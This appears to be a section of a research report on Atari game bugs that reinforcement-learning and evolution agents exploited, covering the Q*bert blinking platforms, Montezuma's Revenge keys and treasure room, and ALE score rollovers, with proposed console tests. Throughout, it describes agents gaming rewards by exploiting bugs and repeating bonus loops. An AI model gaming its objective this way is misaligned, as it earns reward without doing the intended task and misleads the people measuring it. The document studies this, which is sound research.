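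| Byte 80 in the blinking state | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Stays at Coily's horizontal position, or keeps returning to it | Strong support for the theory |
| Stays above zero but has no connection with Coily | The timer holds up the round, but something else is changing it |
| Reaches zero while the round continues | The timer is not what holds up the round |

To recognize Coily's position, the researcher also needs to know which other bytes describe him. _OCAtari_ (2023), a toolkit that identifies objects in ALE games, tracks Coily in Q*bert and would be a good place to start.

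A match would only show a correlation. To test for a cause, the researcher could hold byte 80 at a fixed number at the end of an ordinary round. If the theory is right, the score should keep rising even though Coily is nowhere near row 7. In the blinking state, moving Coily back to a real row should let the round end. The researcher could then find the faulty instruction with a debugger that stops whenever the game writes to $D0.

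The saved state that ChildOfCv asked for would be tiny. The 128 bytes of RAM are enough to specify the state of a joystick game like Q*bert, as _Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games_ (2021) argues. But the test needs the original ROM, because a rewritten version of the game would contain the stray write only if its programmers had copied it. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), for example, rewrote Atari games by hand in _JAXtari_ to make them faster and easier to modify.

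### Luring Coily off the pyramid

The other strange Q*bert strategy the Freiburg team found was less novel. The agent collects some points, then stops working on the pyramid and waits for Coily to come close. It jumps off the edge, Coily follows, and the agent gets the points for killing him. It does this repeatedly.

Players had several versions of this trick. The Atari Compendium credits Tom E. Swingle with one in which Q*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind and does not lose a life. FujiSkunk described the same jump in mckafka99's thread and said that it worked every time. He also described a less reliable method, in which the player lures Coily to the top cube and then hops down the pyramid, back and forth across the gap in the middle, until Coily jumps to his death. The agent's version differs mainly in where Q*bert jumps. According to the Compendium,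 he has to jump off to the left, apparently from the left-hand cube just below the top.

Swingle's entry is also evidence of how high the Q*bert counter goes. With his trick, a player can roll the score over "at 100k" without leaving the first pyramid. This matches the limit of 99,999 that Lehman and colleagues give, and makes it less likely that they left out a digit. The screen may show five digits while the game stores six in RAM. If so, the displayed score would roll over several times in a long game, as they describe, and ALE could still report a total near a million without any correction.

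The two papers by members of the Freiburg team differ on what happens to the agent's lives. In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life, but that killing the enemy brings enough points to earn another. Lehman and colleagues write that the game does not count the jump as a lost life, because of a bug they describe as already known.

The later account is more plausible. Killing Coily earns 500 points, so the agent could regain a life with every kill only if the game awarded an extra life about every 500 points. Finishing the first pyramid earns at least 3,625 points, which would mean seven extra lives in the first round alone. The Compendium's description of the trick also implies that the agent loses no life, and FujiSkunk said the same of the version he knew. If the preprint is wrong, the mistake would be easy to make, because Q*bert visibly falls to his death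 and then returns.

A recording of the jump can settle which account is right, because the game displays the spare Q*berts at the top of the screen, as Arcade History notes. The preprint is right if their number drops and then recovers when the 500 points arrive, while Lehman and colleagues are right if it never changes.

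## The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge, July to December 2018

OpenAI researcher Tim Salimans had advised the Freiburg team on its version of his evolution strategy. For Montezuma's Revenge, he and Richard Chen instead used reinforcement learning to train an agent that scored 74,500 points, more than any previously published result. OpenAI announced the score on 4 July in a blog post, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), and Salimans and Chen (2018) published the full algorithm under the same title in December. Almost nine minutes into the recorded game, a key reappears, and the agent uses it to take a different route from its human demonstrators.

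The demonstration was necessary because random play almost never earns a reward in this game, which leaves a learner that relies on chance successes with almost nothing to learn from. To reach the first reward, the key in the first room, Panama Joe has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of the five parts, and Salimans and Chen report that random actions produce a reward only about once in half a million steps.

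### A start point that moves backwards

Salimans and Chen recorded one game themselves, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They released it as OpenAI's *atari-demo* (2017). The recording lasts about 15 minutes and ends with a score of 71,500 points. They describe themselves as novices and say experts have scored more than ten times as much without such help.

The recording contains the game state at each step, so training can resume from any point in it. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, had already started an agent from points in human games. Salimans and Chen added a schedule that gradually moves the starting point from the end of the demonstration to its beginning, and found this schedule vital.

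The procedure uses T for the length of the demonstration and τ for the current start point:

1. Set τ to T, the end of the demonstration.
2. Each of many parallel workers picks a start at random from a short stretch ending at τ, and loads the save state for that moment.
3. The worker feeds the network the last few moves that the demonstrators made before that moment, so that the network's memory matches the situation. The network doesn't learn from these moves.
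4. The network plays until the episode ends. The worker counts a success if the network has earned at least as many points since the start as the demonstrators earned from the same moment on.
5. A central program collects the games and updates the network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy gradient method.
6. If at least 20% of the attempts were successes, the program moves τ back a little.
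7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until τ reaches the beginning of the game.

In the first room, for example, the agent first starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump to reach it. Later it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it has already learned most of what comes after the new start.

The 20% threshold is low, so the start moves back while up to four in five attempts still fall short. The agent continues to practise the later parts of the game because every earlier start leads through them.

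### The blind cliff walk

Salimans and Chen demonstrate the advantage on a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, in which an agent walks along a cliff in N steps. At each step, one of its two actions moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge, back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, and nothing the agent learns about one step helps with another.

A random walker has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of getting all 20 steps right, so it needs about a million tries to reach its first reward. Most tries end after a step or two, for a total of about two million steps.

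Now suppose the agent starts one step from the end. It has a 50% chance of picking the right action, so it needs two tries on average. It then starts two steps from the end, where it has to find only one new action because it already knows the last one. If it remembered every action after a single success, the whole walk would take about 40 tries. The successful tries, one from each starting point, would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and the falls would add about 20.

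A real learner needs several successes before it repeats an action reliably, so the actual number of tries is higher. But it still grows roughly with the square of the walk's length, so 20 steps take on the order of 20 × 20 = 400 tries. Doubling the length to 40 steps multiplies this by four, while the random walker then needs about a trillion tries. Salimans and Chen ran a standard policy gradient learner on walks of different lengths, with 20 random seeds, and found that the number of tries also grew exponentially from the usual start and quadratically with the moving start.

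The July post had claimed linear growth. Both claims can be right, because the number of tries grows linearly but later tries take longer, so the number of steps grows quadratically.

### Why the agent could leave the demonstrated route

The cliff has only one safe path, but Montezuma's Revenge has many, and the success test doesn't specify which one to take. If r is the agent's reward at each step and r̃ the demonstrators', an attempt from start point τ* succeeds when

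Σ r ≥ Σ r̃, with both sums running from τ* to the end of the episode

This condition does not depend on which rooms the agent visits or which buttons it presses. If the demonstrators earned another 20,000 points after a given moment, an agent that earns 20,000 in other rooms also passes. Imitation learning, by contrast, would penalize the agent for departing from the recording. The test controls only where the agent starts, while PPO rewards additional points, so an agent that has tied the demonstrators still gains from beating them.

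The agent could rarely reach the exact states in the recording, because it chose its actions at a different rate from the demonstrators and partly at random. So it had to learn to play from similar states.

A detour for a key takes time and helps only later, when the key opens a door. Whether a learner finds the detour worthwhile depends on its discount factor, the number by which it multiplies a reward for each decision it has to wait. The code release, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), gives values between 0.999 and 0.9999. If the agent makes 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away keeps 41% of its value at the lower setting and 91% at the higher. A more common value is 0.99, which *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses for a recent agent called Wayfarer. At 0.99, the same reward would keep about 0.01% of its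 value, and a learner would have almost no reason to go back for a key.

The save states may have helped too. If the game keeps a timer for the key's return, the save states include it. A worker that starts from the eighth minute of the demonstration would then begin with most of the wait already over. It could find the key by wandering into the right room, without learning to wait first. Salimans and Chen don't describe when in training the detour appeared, so this is only a guess.

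### 74,500 points, once

The team trained the agent for two weeks with 1,024 workers on 128 graphics processors. It played about 50 billion frames, which would take a console about 26 years. Its recorded game lasts roughly 12 minutes and ends with 74,500 points. The best earlier result in Salimans and Chen's comparison was 41,098, from a DeepMind agent that learned from YouTube videos.

This number comes from only one successful run. According to OpenAI, some runs never converged, and the one that did had to be restarted from a saved checkpoint halfway through. One run is not enough to tell whether the algorithm would usually find the key or was lucky.

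The agent's skill was also fragile:

| Test condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded game | 74,500 |
| 0 to 30 idle steps at the start | Most games reach at least the demonstrators' 71,500 |
| Sticky actions with probability 0.25 | 10,000 on average |
| Random action with probability 0.01 | 8,400 on average |

A 12-minute game contains about 10,800 decisions, so a 1% chance of a random action at each decision means roughly a hundred unwanted moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, one unwanted move on a ledge can cause a fatal fall to the floor. Salimans and Chen say that such disturbances also lower human players' scores, though by less.

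The idle steps hardly mattered here, unlike in Q*bert, where they probably decided whether the network reached the blinking platforms. The drop in score under sticky actions is weak evidence about the key, because the agent probably lost its lives in ordinary jumps and never had the opportunity to use the returned key. It averaged 10,000 points, so most games must have ended long before the stage that a player earning 74,500 points in 12 minutes would reach in the ninth minute.

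### Two accounts of minute 4:25

OpenAI published a double-speed recording of the game. The key reappears at 4:25 in the video, about 8:50 into play. The code release and the paper both refer to this moment but explain it differently.

| | Code release | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Between 4 July and 22 November 2018 | December 2018 |
| Wording | "a flaw in the emulator" | "feature of the game that was unknown to us" |
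| Why the key returns | The agent exploits the flaw and so makes it return | Enough time has passed |
| Consequence | Something not present in the demonstration | The agent can proceed in a different way |
| Console test or study of the ROM | None reported | None reported |

The date of the first account is a little uncertain. OpenAI opened the code's online repository on 4 July, the day of the blog post, and last changed it on 22 November, so the sentence about the flaw could date from any time in between, although such text is normally published with the release. OpenAI never corrected the sentence. A copy of the page from January 2025 still has the old wording, and several later lists of AI exploits repeated it.

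The accounts also differ on whether the agent triggers the key's return, as in the first, or merely takes advantage of a key that returns by itself, as in the second. The second account is more specific and therefore easier to test, since anyone can take a key and wait to see whether it reappears.

Salimans and Chen don't say why they changed their minds. They may have looked at the code, asked an experienced player, or noticed that the key always returns after a while. Their correction deserves some weight because researchers seldom have a reason to withdraw an explanation that nobody has challenged. But without a stated reason, it is little more than a second opinion from the same people.

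The agent trained from save states, but by the end it played from the beginning of the game without the demonstration, so a broken save state can't explain the reappearing key. The key is also visible on the screen and opens a door, so how ALE reads the score is irrelevant.

### Do keys return in the Atari 2600 version?

The best independent evidence comes from a Google Research paper, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026). Mhammedi and Cohan trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a new search method, followed by the backward schedule that Salimans and Chen introduced. They report that the key in the first room returns after a long enough delay. Some of their best agents regularly walk back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan call this "a feature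 of the game, not a bug".

Their agents also trained with sticky actions, which would have made it hard to learn a trick that depended on a precise sequence of inputs. So the key's return evidently requires little more than time, as the 2018 paper claimed.

Mhammedi and Cohan saw the key return repeatedly because its return was part of a second oddity they discovered. The middle room of each level has a rope on the right and a platform where a skull rolls. If Panama Joe jumps left from the rope while carrying a key and touches the platform, the key disappears and the player receives points. He can then return to the first room, wait for the next key and repeat this indefinitely. The player also loses a key and gains points at a door, so the game may be treating the platform as a door.

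Because this loop kept the search on the same level, the team wrote a detector that compared part of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room and checked for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If both matched at the moment of a reward, the program discarded that attempt. Mhammedi and Cohan call the loss of the key at the platform a bug and its return a feature, but they report no console test for either.

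Both teams saw the key return in ALE, which is built on the Stella emulator. Their observations confirm that it returns regularly, but a consistent error in Stella would look the same to both teams. Mhammedi and Cohan also cite the 2018 paper for the key's return, so they may have called it a "feature" partly because of what they read there.

They also write that waiting for the key is sometimes necessary, because certain levels require the first room's key several times. This could settle whether the key's return was intended, since if a level is impossible without a returning key, the programmer must have wanted it to return.

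Speedrunners' notes don't support this for the early levels, where a careful player doesn't need the first key twice. Lobsterzelda (2019), in *Submission #6398*, describes a run through all three distinct levels of the 2600 version in three minutes. In each level, the player needs one key to leave the first room and two of the three other keys to open the doors before the treasure room. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* also reports that level one has four keys and requires three.

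The fourth level can probably be completed without it too. DrD2k9 (2019), in *Submission #6408*, collected every item in three levels in five and a half minutes. The site's judge, feos, then replayed the level three inputs in level four and found all items in the same places. The agents of Mhammedi and Cohan may have met a stricter layout in later levels, or they may have wasted keys earlier and needed a replacement.

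A weaker reason why a programmer might have wanted the first key to return is that players can waste keys. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, the player must save two keys for the third-to-last room. The level has four keys and requires three, so a player who wasted two could not finish it. If the first key returns, that player loses time but can continue. A programmer with only a few kilobytes to work with might well have chosen this simple solution, although no statement by the programmer confirms it.

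Players' guides and notes are otherwise silent:

- Neither speedrun description mentions a returning key. The shorter run averages a minute per level and the longer one less than two, so there was little time for the key to return and no reason to go back for it.
- The Atari Compendium lists oddities of the cartridge, such as an exit that nobody can reach and a way to stay in the treasure room, but no returning key.
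- Parker Brothers' manual for the Atari 5200, ColecoVision and Commodore 64 versions explains that each key stays in the inventory until the player uses it. It doesn't mention keys coming back, but those versions are different programs.

The Compendium does not mention the returning key, which is slight evidence against a rule that makes it return. The people who found an invisible wall by altering the program had studied this cartridge closely, and a key that returns in plain view should be easier to notice than the wall. But a collector of bugs might see the key return, take it for a normal part of the game and leave it off the list.

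The key's return seems considerably more likely to come from a rule in the game than from an emulator flaw. An error in Stella would have to repeatedly restore the record of one key after a delay, without visibly disturbing the rest of the game. A timer and a short instruction in the ROM would do the same thing with much less coincidence. It was still reasonable to suspect the emulator in 2018, because the authors had never seen a key return.

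### What a console test would show

The two accounts make opposite predictions for a real console. A game bug is also possible.

| Explanation | Key on a real console | Key in a current Stella | Instructions in the ROM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator flaw | Doesn't return | Doesn't return, unless the flaw is still there | Nothing that would restore the key |
| Rule | Returns after the same delay | Returns after the same delay | A timer and a step that restores the key |
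| Game bug | Returns after the same delay | Returns after the same delay | Code for another purpose that also restores the key |

This experiment is far easier than the one for Q*bert because it needs no exact timing. A researcher would first measure how long the key takes to reappear in ALE by taking it from the first room, leaving through a door and returning at different times. Someone with a cartridge would then repeat this on a console, waiting at least twice as long before returning. If the key reappears there too, Stella is not the cause.

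For the same reason, a negative result would be stronger evidence. If the key always returned in ALE but never on the console, even after the same moves and a longer wait, an emulator flaw would be the obvious explanation.

A search of the machine code would show whether the key's reappearance is a rule of the game or a bug, and feos has supplied a place to start. While checking DrD2k9's run, he put the torch into Panama Joe's inventory by setting the highest bit of the byte at address $41. The console's RAM begins at a higher address, so he evidently counted from the start of RAM, as ALE does, which makes it byte 65. The other items probably have bits in the same byte.

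A researcher could record all 128 bytes of RAM from when the first room is empty until the key returns. The byte that tracks the key would differ between the start and end of the recording, and a byte that counts steadily up or down in between could be the timer. A debugger set to stop when the game changes the key's byte would then identify the instruction that changes it. If that instruction follows a check of the timer and does nothing else, the key's return is almost certainly deliberate.

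### How much of the score came from the key

No one has published how many points the agent gained from the key. The agent beat the demonstration by 3,000 points, and Salimans and Chen explain that it picked up more diamonds along the way. In Parker Brothers' manual, a jewel is worth 1,000 points, a key 50 and a door 300. If a jewel is worth the same on the 2600, three more of them would account for the whole difference.

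The key may still have helped the agent indirectly. When it reappeared, the agent's game had about three minutes left, enough to score nearly 20,000 points at its average rate of 6,200 points a minute. All of those points depended on the key if the agent could not have continued without it, but perhaps none did if the agent could have fetched another key nearby. The key may also partly explain why the agent needed only 12 minutes where the demonstrators took 15, but other shortcuts could explain that too.

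OpenAI offered the trained network for download, so researchers can test the key's effect directly. A researcher could save copies of the game just before the agent turns towards the key, delete the key from memory in half of them, and let the network play on many times from each. The difference in average final score would show how much this network depends on the key. That difference would probably overstate the key's value, because the network never learned what to do without it. A fairer comparison would first train the network further in a version of the game where keys don't return.

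The returning key contributed more to scores in the later work. Mhammedi and Cohan's final agents averaged 196,312 points over ten training runs, and individual runs averaged between 130,501 and 263,111. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the especially high scores of the best runs to agents that waited for the key and so finished levels faster. They did not train a comparison group without the returning key, so its share of those scores is also unknown.

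## Endless treasure rooms and score counters that roll over, 2018 to 2021

The backward schedule that Salimans and Chen developed for Montezuma's Revenge soon became part of a stronger method, Go-Explore, which Lehman, Clune and Stanley developed at Uber AI Labs. Go-Explore finds good playthroughs by itself and uses them in place of a human demonstration. On 26 November 2018, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported scores of over two million points. The algorithm got to parts of the game that weaker agents never reach, and it found a way to collect treasure endlessly, which earned it enough points to overflow the score counter.

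### The treasure room "curse"

Players knew how to keep Panama Joe from falling through the floor of the treasure room at the end of a level. According to the Atari Compendium, which credits the trick to Enrique Rodriguez, the player has to keep pushing against the right side of the room, where Joe came in, until the music stops. Joe can then never leave the room, but he can collect as much treasure as the player likes.

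Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, report that their algorithm found the same bug. Its first phase uses no neural network. It builds an archive of situations in the game, called cells, and stores with each one a save state and the moves that led there. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that it has rarely visited.
2. Load the save state.
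3. Make 100 random decisions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the game reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, replace the old entry.

In the basic version, a cell is the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels, so situations that look alike at this size share one entry.

The third step makes the bug fairly easy to find. A program that chose a new random input 15 times a second would almost never push right for several seconds. With 95% repetition, a push has about a 10% chance (0.95⁴⁵) of lasting another three seconds, or 45 decisions. The fourth step keeps the search in the treasure room. Each extra jewel raises the score for a picture already in the archive, so the new entry replaces the old one and the next attempt starts with more points.

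Ecoffet and colleagues ran this version 100 times, and 57 runs solved the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring game used the bug. The average best score over all runs was 57,439 points, which the bug presumably inflated.

The team did not want to train its networks on such games, so it discarded every game that had not reached the highest level in its run's archive. Because the bug traps the player, a game that reached level two cannot have used it in level one. The filter would miss a game that used the bug in the highest level, but only one of the 100 runs solved level two, so few games can have come near a second treasure room. The networks trained on the remaining games averaged 43,763 points.

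A second version of Go-Explore receives some knowledge of the game. Its cells record Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he holds. When it picks a cell, it multiplies the cell's weight by

0.1^(highest level reached − level of the cell)

A cell one level behind the front therefore has a tenth of its normal weight, and a cell two levels behind has a hundredth. The search soon stops returning to old treasure rooms, and Ecoffet and colleagues found that it didn't use the bug in any of its highest-scoring games.

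### Whether the 18-million-point record depends on the bug

The highest score in the 2019 paper is 18,003,200 points, from an agent trained on games that the second version found. The team had removed the time limit, and the agent solved 1,441 levels in the equivalent of 28.7 hours of play before it lost its last life.

The number of levels shows that the score does not depend on the bug. An agent that triggers the bug can't leave the treasure room, so this one must have left 1,441 treasure rooms normally and could have used the bug only in the last, unfinished level. Its average of 12,494 points per level also looks ordinary, since the games it trained on had scores of 35,200 to 51,900 for three levels, or roughly 11,700 to 17,300 per level.

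The later scores are harder to check. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 1,731,645 points within a limit of 400,000 frames. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play. The main text does not give the number of levels these agents solved. Neither the main text nor the methods section mentions the treasure room, although the methods section refers to a supplement on problems with ALE.

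The newer agents averaged 1,731,645 points in at most 111 minutes, or at least 15,600 points a minute, compared with about 10,500 for the 2019 record. They may have moved faster or collected more in each level. The treasure room bug is an unlikely explanation because the 2021 search gave old levels the same low weight, though a trapped agent could score almost as fast by picking up a 1,000-point jewel every four seconds. Counting the levels in a recording would settle the question.

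### A bug in the cartridge, probably

The treasure-room bug is most likely in the ROM. It seems unlikely to be an intended rule, because a programmer who wanted to reward the player with endless treasure would probably not have made it impossible to continue the game. An emulator flaw is possible in principle, since Go-Explore ran in ALE and the Atari Compendium doesn't say whether its picture of the result comes from a console. A console test would be much easier than for Q*bert, because the player only has to reach the first treasure room and hold the joystick to the right.

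The treasure-room bug resembles the blinking platforms. In both games, the level ends but the next one doesn't begin, and the game continues to award points. The player's joystick input in the last seconds of the level affects both bugs. The difference is that players had already written down how to trigger the treasure-room bug, so Go-Explore rediscovered a known trick.

### Losing a million points by playing well

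A score counter that rolls over penalizes an agent for playing well, unlike the Q*bert bug, which rewards the agent for jumping around a finished pyramid.

Toromanoff and colleagues encountered this problem in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. When the score reaches one million, the counter returns to zero and the agent receives a reward of about minus one million. They write that the emulator sends this reward, but by this report's definitions it is an interface fault, because the rollover is normal for such a game and the error lies in ALE's subtraction.

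Suppose the counter in Asterix stands at 999,500 and the agent earns 1,000 points. The counter now shows 500, and ALE calculates

500 − 999,500 = −999,000

The agent should have received +1,000. Its total for the game drops from 999,500 to 500, and it has to start again. At the end of a game, the reported total is the number of points earned minus one million for each rollover:

| Agent | Points earned | Rollovers | Total reported by ALE |
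|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Strong | 1,030,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Nearly perfect | 3,250,000 | 3 | 250,000 |

When a score counter rolls over at one million, only the last six digits of the score remain. If a very strong agent's true scores vary by several million points from game to game, those digits are practically random. Its reported average will be close to 500,000 however well it plays, so a weaker agent that always earns 700,000 will appear better.

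Toromanoff and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained an agent called Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Asterix. Its scores rose to a million and then collapsed to random values between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. They noticed the same pattern in scores that other teams published for Rainbow and a related agent, Ape-X.

The fault probably distorts the reported scores more than it harms the training of such agents. Rainbow clips rewards, which turns −999,000 into −1, so a rollover affects its training no more than any other small penalty. An evolution strategy that ranks whole games by their unclipped totals lacks this protection.

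Toromanoff and colleagues propose a simple check for rollovers based on very large negative rewards. None of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000, so anything lower is most probably a rollover, and they recommend ignoring it. In the example, this would leave the total at 999,500 when the agent had earned 1,000,500. Adding one million to the false reward would be more accurate, because −999,000 + 1,000,000 gives the correct 1,000 points.

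### Scores that stop just short of a million

The fault affects more games than these three. The 2021 Go-Explore paper lists the scores that the first phase of the algorithm reached in 55 Atari games, and several lie suspiciously close to one million:

| Game | Average best score | Points short of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 999,999 | 1 |
| Yars' Revenge | 999,998 | 2 |
| Frostbite | 999,990 | 10 |
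| Q*bert | 999,975 | 25 |
| Road Runner | 999,900 | 100 |
| Asterix | 999,500 | 500 |
| BattleZone | 998,800 | 1,200 |
| Chopper Command | 996,220 | 3,780 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and is so high that every run must have come within 20,000 points of a million. Eight games with different rules and point values would not all stop there by chance. The Q*bert figure is the largest multiple of 25 below a million, which supports the six-digit counter with plain subtraction that the Freiburg scores suggested.

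Go-Explore's scores end up so close to the limit because of its rules for keeping and counting them. The archive replaces an entry only when the new score is higher, or equal but reached faster. A game that passes a million drops to a total near zero, so it can't replace an entry at 999,500. Ecoffet and colleagues also counted only scores at the end of an episode. The search therefore favours games that end, through a lost life or the time limit, just before the counter rolls over, so an optimizer that ignores the fault during the search can end up with a strategy that stops scoring near a million points.

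The team patched ALE for the 2021 paper so that scores in Montezuma's Revenge could pass a million, because the human world record is 1,219,200 points. The 2019 record of 18 million must also have involved some correction, since subtraction from a six-digit counter cannot give a total above 999,999. Because of the same limit, an agent in an unpatched copy of ALE could collect jewels in the treasure room for hours and still finish with a reported score of a few thousand.

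Ecoffet and colleagues worked around another ALE bug in Montezuma's Revenge by ending the episode whenever the agent died. They did this in a version of Go-Explore that uses a trained network to return to its cells.

These changes were made for one team's experiments and do not protect researchers who use another copy of ALE. A researcher can check any version by writing a value just below a million into the bytes that hold the score, letting the agent earn a few points, and looking at the reward. If the reward is a small positive number, the game handles the rollover correctly. Each game needs its own test because ALE has a separate file for each.

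### Games that never end

The third kind of defect gives the agent neither reward nor penalty. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Yars' Revenge sometimes hangs forever and that BattleZone does so more regularly. They came across both cases by chance and think other games may have the same problem.

The usual time limit of 5 or 30 minutes had hidden this defect. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted to remove the limit because human players set their records over several hours, but they report that a single stuck game can then spoil an agent's whole training. Even with their emergency limit of 100 hours, such a game would last 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the 200 million on which they trained each agent.

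Their solution is to end an episode after five minutes (18,000 frames) without a reward, which stops stuck games but lets a good player continue for hours. The rule works whether the cause is in the cartridge, in Stella or in ALE, which is useful because nobody has established where these two faults are. An AtariAge user remembered BattleZone continuing after the last life on a modern console. This may be the same fault, but in his case the score counter still worked.

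A game can seem stuck without containing an error. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press a button to start, and sometimes again after losing a life. An agent that has not learned this can wait for a long time. Toromanoff and colleagues call this "definitely not a bug" and say that a general agent should learn to press the button.

They also found agents that kept collecting points from the same small source throughout training. In Bank Heist, bonuses return when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. Agents behaved similarly in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The Bank Heist loop relies on what looks like an ordinary rule of the game, and the agent scored poorly. Reward clipping may encourage such loops.

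The five-minute rule does not stop these loops because every bonus restarts the clock. For the same reason, it would not end a game in which the agent had found the blinking platforms or the endless treasure room.

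## Whether other algorithms could find the Q*bert bug, 2018 to 2026

In October 2017, four months before the Freiburg preprint, a reinforcement learner called QR-DQN-1 averaged 572,510 points in Q*bert, most likely because it had found the same bug. That score is evidence against some popular accounts, which credited evolution for the blinking platforms. Geeks Are Sexy, a technology blog, argued that an evolution strategy had the edge over reinforcement learning because a player seems to need some moves that look like poor choices at the time.

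### Why evolution might have an advantage

The noise an ES adds to a network's weights stays the same for a whole game, so an odd behavior, such as pausing after each round, lasts throughout. An RL agent such as DQN usually explores by replacing single moves with random ones, which rarely produces a pause. The Freiburg ES also ranked whole games, each spanning several lives, without clipping or discounting rewards.

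Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that evolution strategies don't depend on how rewards are distributed and don't need carefully tuned discount factors. They add that evolution explores better on some problems, so different training runs can end in qualitatively different solutions.

Lehman and colleagues describe evolution as an unintended debugger and give many examples. In one, an optimizer that did not use evolution produced two families of lens designs that looked optimal. Evolution beat them by a factor of two, with a design that included a lens over 20 metres thick. But the organizers chose the collection's 32 stories from those they gathered through digital evolution mailing lists. The collection shows that evolution often exploits errors, but it cannot show that other optimizers do so less often.

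The opposing view is that any optimizer that reaches the blinking state will favor it, because the state yields far more points than ordinary play. RL agents can exploit bugs, and *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes using them to look for exploits such as walls that a player can walk through. A lucky find may not require evolution. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Felipe Such and others at Uber, in which simple random search beat carefully designed RL and ES algorithms on some Atari games.

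The blog's argument about poor choices is weak in this case. The agent in the Freiburg recording throws away three lives, but nobody has shown that the bug requires this. The other known conditions are finishing the pyramid, probably with Coily close by, and pausing for a split second afterwards. The pause carries no penalty, and every competent agent finishes pyramids.

### Would clipping hide the points?

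Clipping can hide the size of a large reward. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of Bowling, where a perfect series of strikes brings one reward of 300. Clipping reduces this to 1, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

Whether the same would happen in Q*bert depends on how the points are spread across decisions. A high-scoring Freiburg game earned about 981,000 points in 25,000 decisions, an average of 39 per decision. An agent with clipped rewards receives at most 1 per decision, so its total reward depends on how many decisions earn any points.

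C51, a strong reinforcement learning agent from 2017, scored 23,784 in Q*bert. Scores in this game are multiples of 25, so a game with that score contains at most 951 rewarded decisions.

| Points added at a time in the blinking state | Rewarded decisions in a full game | Compared with a 23,784-point game |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25,000 | At least 26 times as many |
| 100 | 9,810 | At least 10 times as many |
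| 3,100 (the whole bonus) | 316 | Possibly fewer |

Only the last case would make the exploit unattractive, and it is unlikely, so clipping alone would probably not hide the bug. Lehman and colleagues write that the agent is "constantly gaining" points, which suggests small additions. The theory that a bonus timer never reaches zero also implies a gradual count.

A gradual count would also make the ordinary bonus worth more to an agent trained on clipped rewards. At 39 points per decision, the 3,100-point bonus would take about 79 decisions to count, so it could yield up to 79 clipped rewards instead of one. The agent would then have a good reason to learn to finish pyramids, which it must do before it can find the bug.

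### Would discounting hide them?

Suppose the agent has just finished a pyramid. Let r be its average clipped reward per decision while the bonus is running, γ the discount factor, and V the discounted value of starting the next pyramid. A normal bonus lasts about 79 decisions, so the two possible futures are worth

normal ending = r(1 − γ⁷⁹)/(1 − γ) + γ⁷⁹V

blinking platforms = r/(1 − γ)

The difference is γ⁷⁹ · [r/(1 − γ) − V], so the agent prefers the blinking platforms if an endless bonus is worth more than a new pyramid.

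If the bonus arrives 100 points at a time, the agent receives about 5.9 rewards a second. To match this in the new round, it would have to change 5.9 cubes a second and finish all 21 in under four seconds. Staying with the blinking platforms is therefore still better for any realistic player, whatever the discount factor.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 31 seconds contain 99% of the value of an endless stream of points, so an exploit that lasts 28 minutes is worth barely more to the agent than one that lasts half a minute. The agent would also have little reason to prepare the trigger a minute in advance, but the trigger seems to depend mainly on the last few seconds of the round.

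One comparison goes against the argument for evolution. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) presents a version of the RL agent Ape-X that compresses large values instead of clipping, and uses a discount factor of 0.999. This version scored 41,420 in Q*bert, or 51,159 with a deeper network. The ordinary Ape-X, with clipping and a shorter horizon, scored 380,152 in the same table. The new version also learned from human demonstrations, which may have kept it closer to normal play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of clipping and the shorter horizon. Still, removing these two supposed handicaps evidently did not lead the agent to a huge score.

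### Lost lives and random moves

Some RL programs treat the loss of a life as the end of a training episode. Toromanoff and colleagues name DQN, Rainbow and IQN as examples. The agent then learns to assign no value to anything after a death, so it would never deliberately lose three lives to reach a better position. This setting would be a serious obstacle if the Q*bert trigger depended on the lost lives, but it matters much less if the trigger depends only on Coily's position and the timing.

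Ending the episode at the first death can hide a bug, as Go-Explore's results in Montezuma's Revenge show. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, ALE's version of the game doesn't let an agent on its last life advance to the next level. The version of Go-Explore that returns to old positions with a trained network had learned to sacrifice lives as a shortcut, so it often reached the treasure room on its last life. The workaround was to end the episode at the first death, and an agent trained that way from the start would probably never have revealed the bug.

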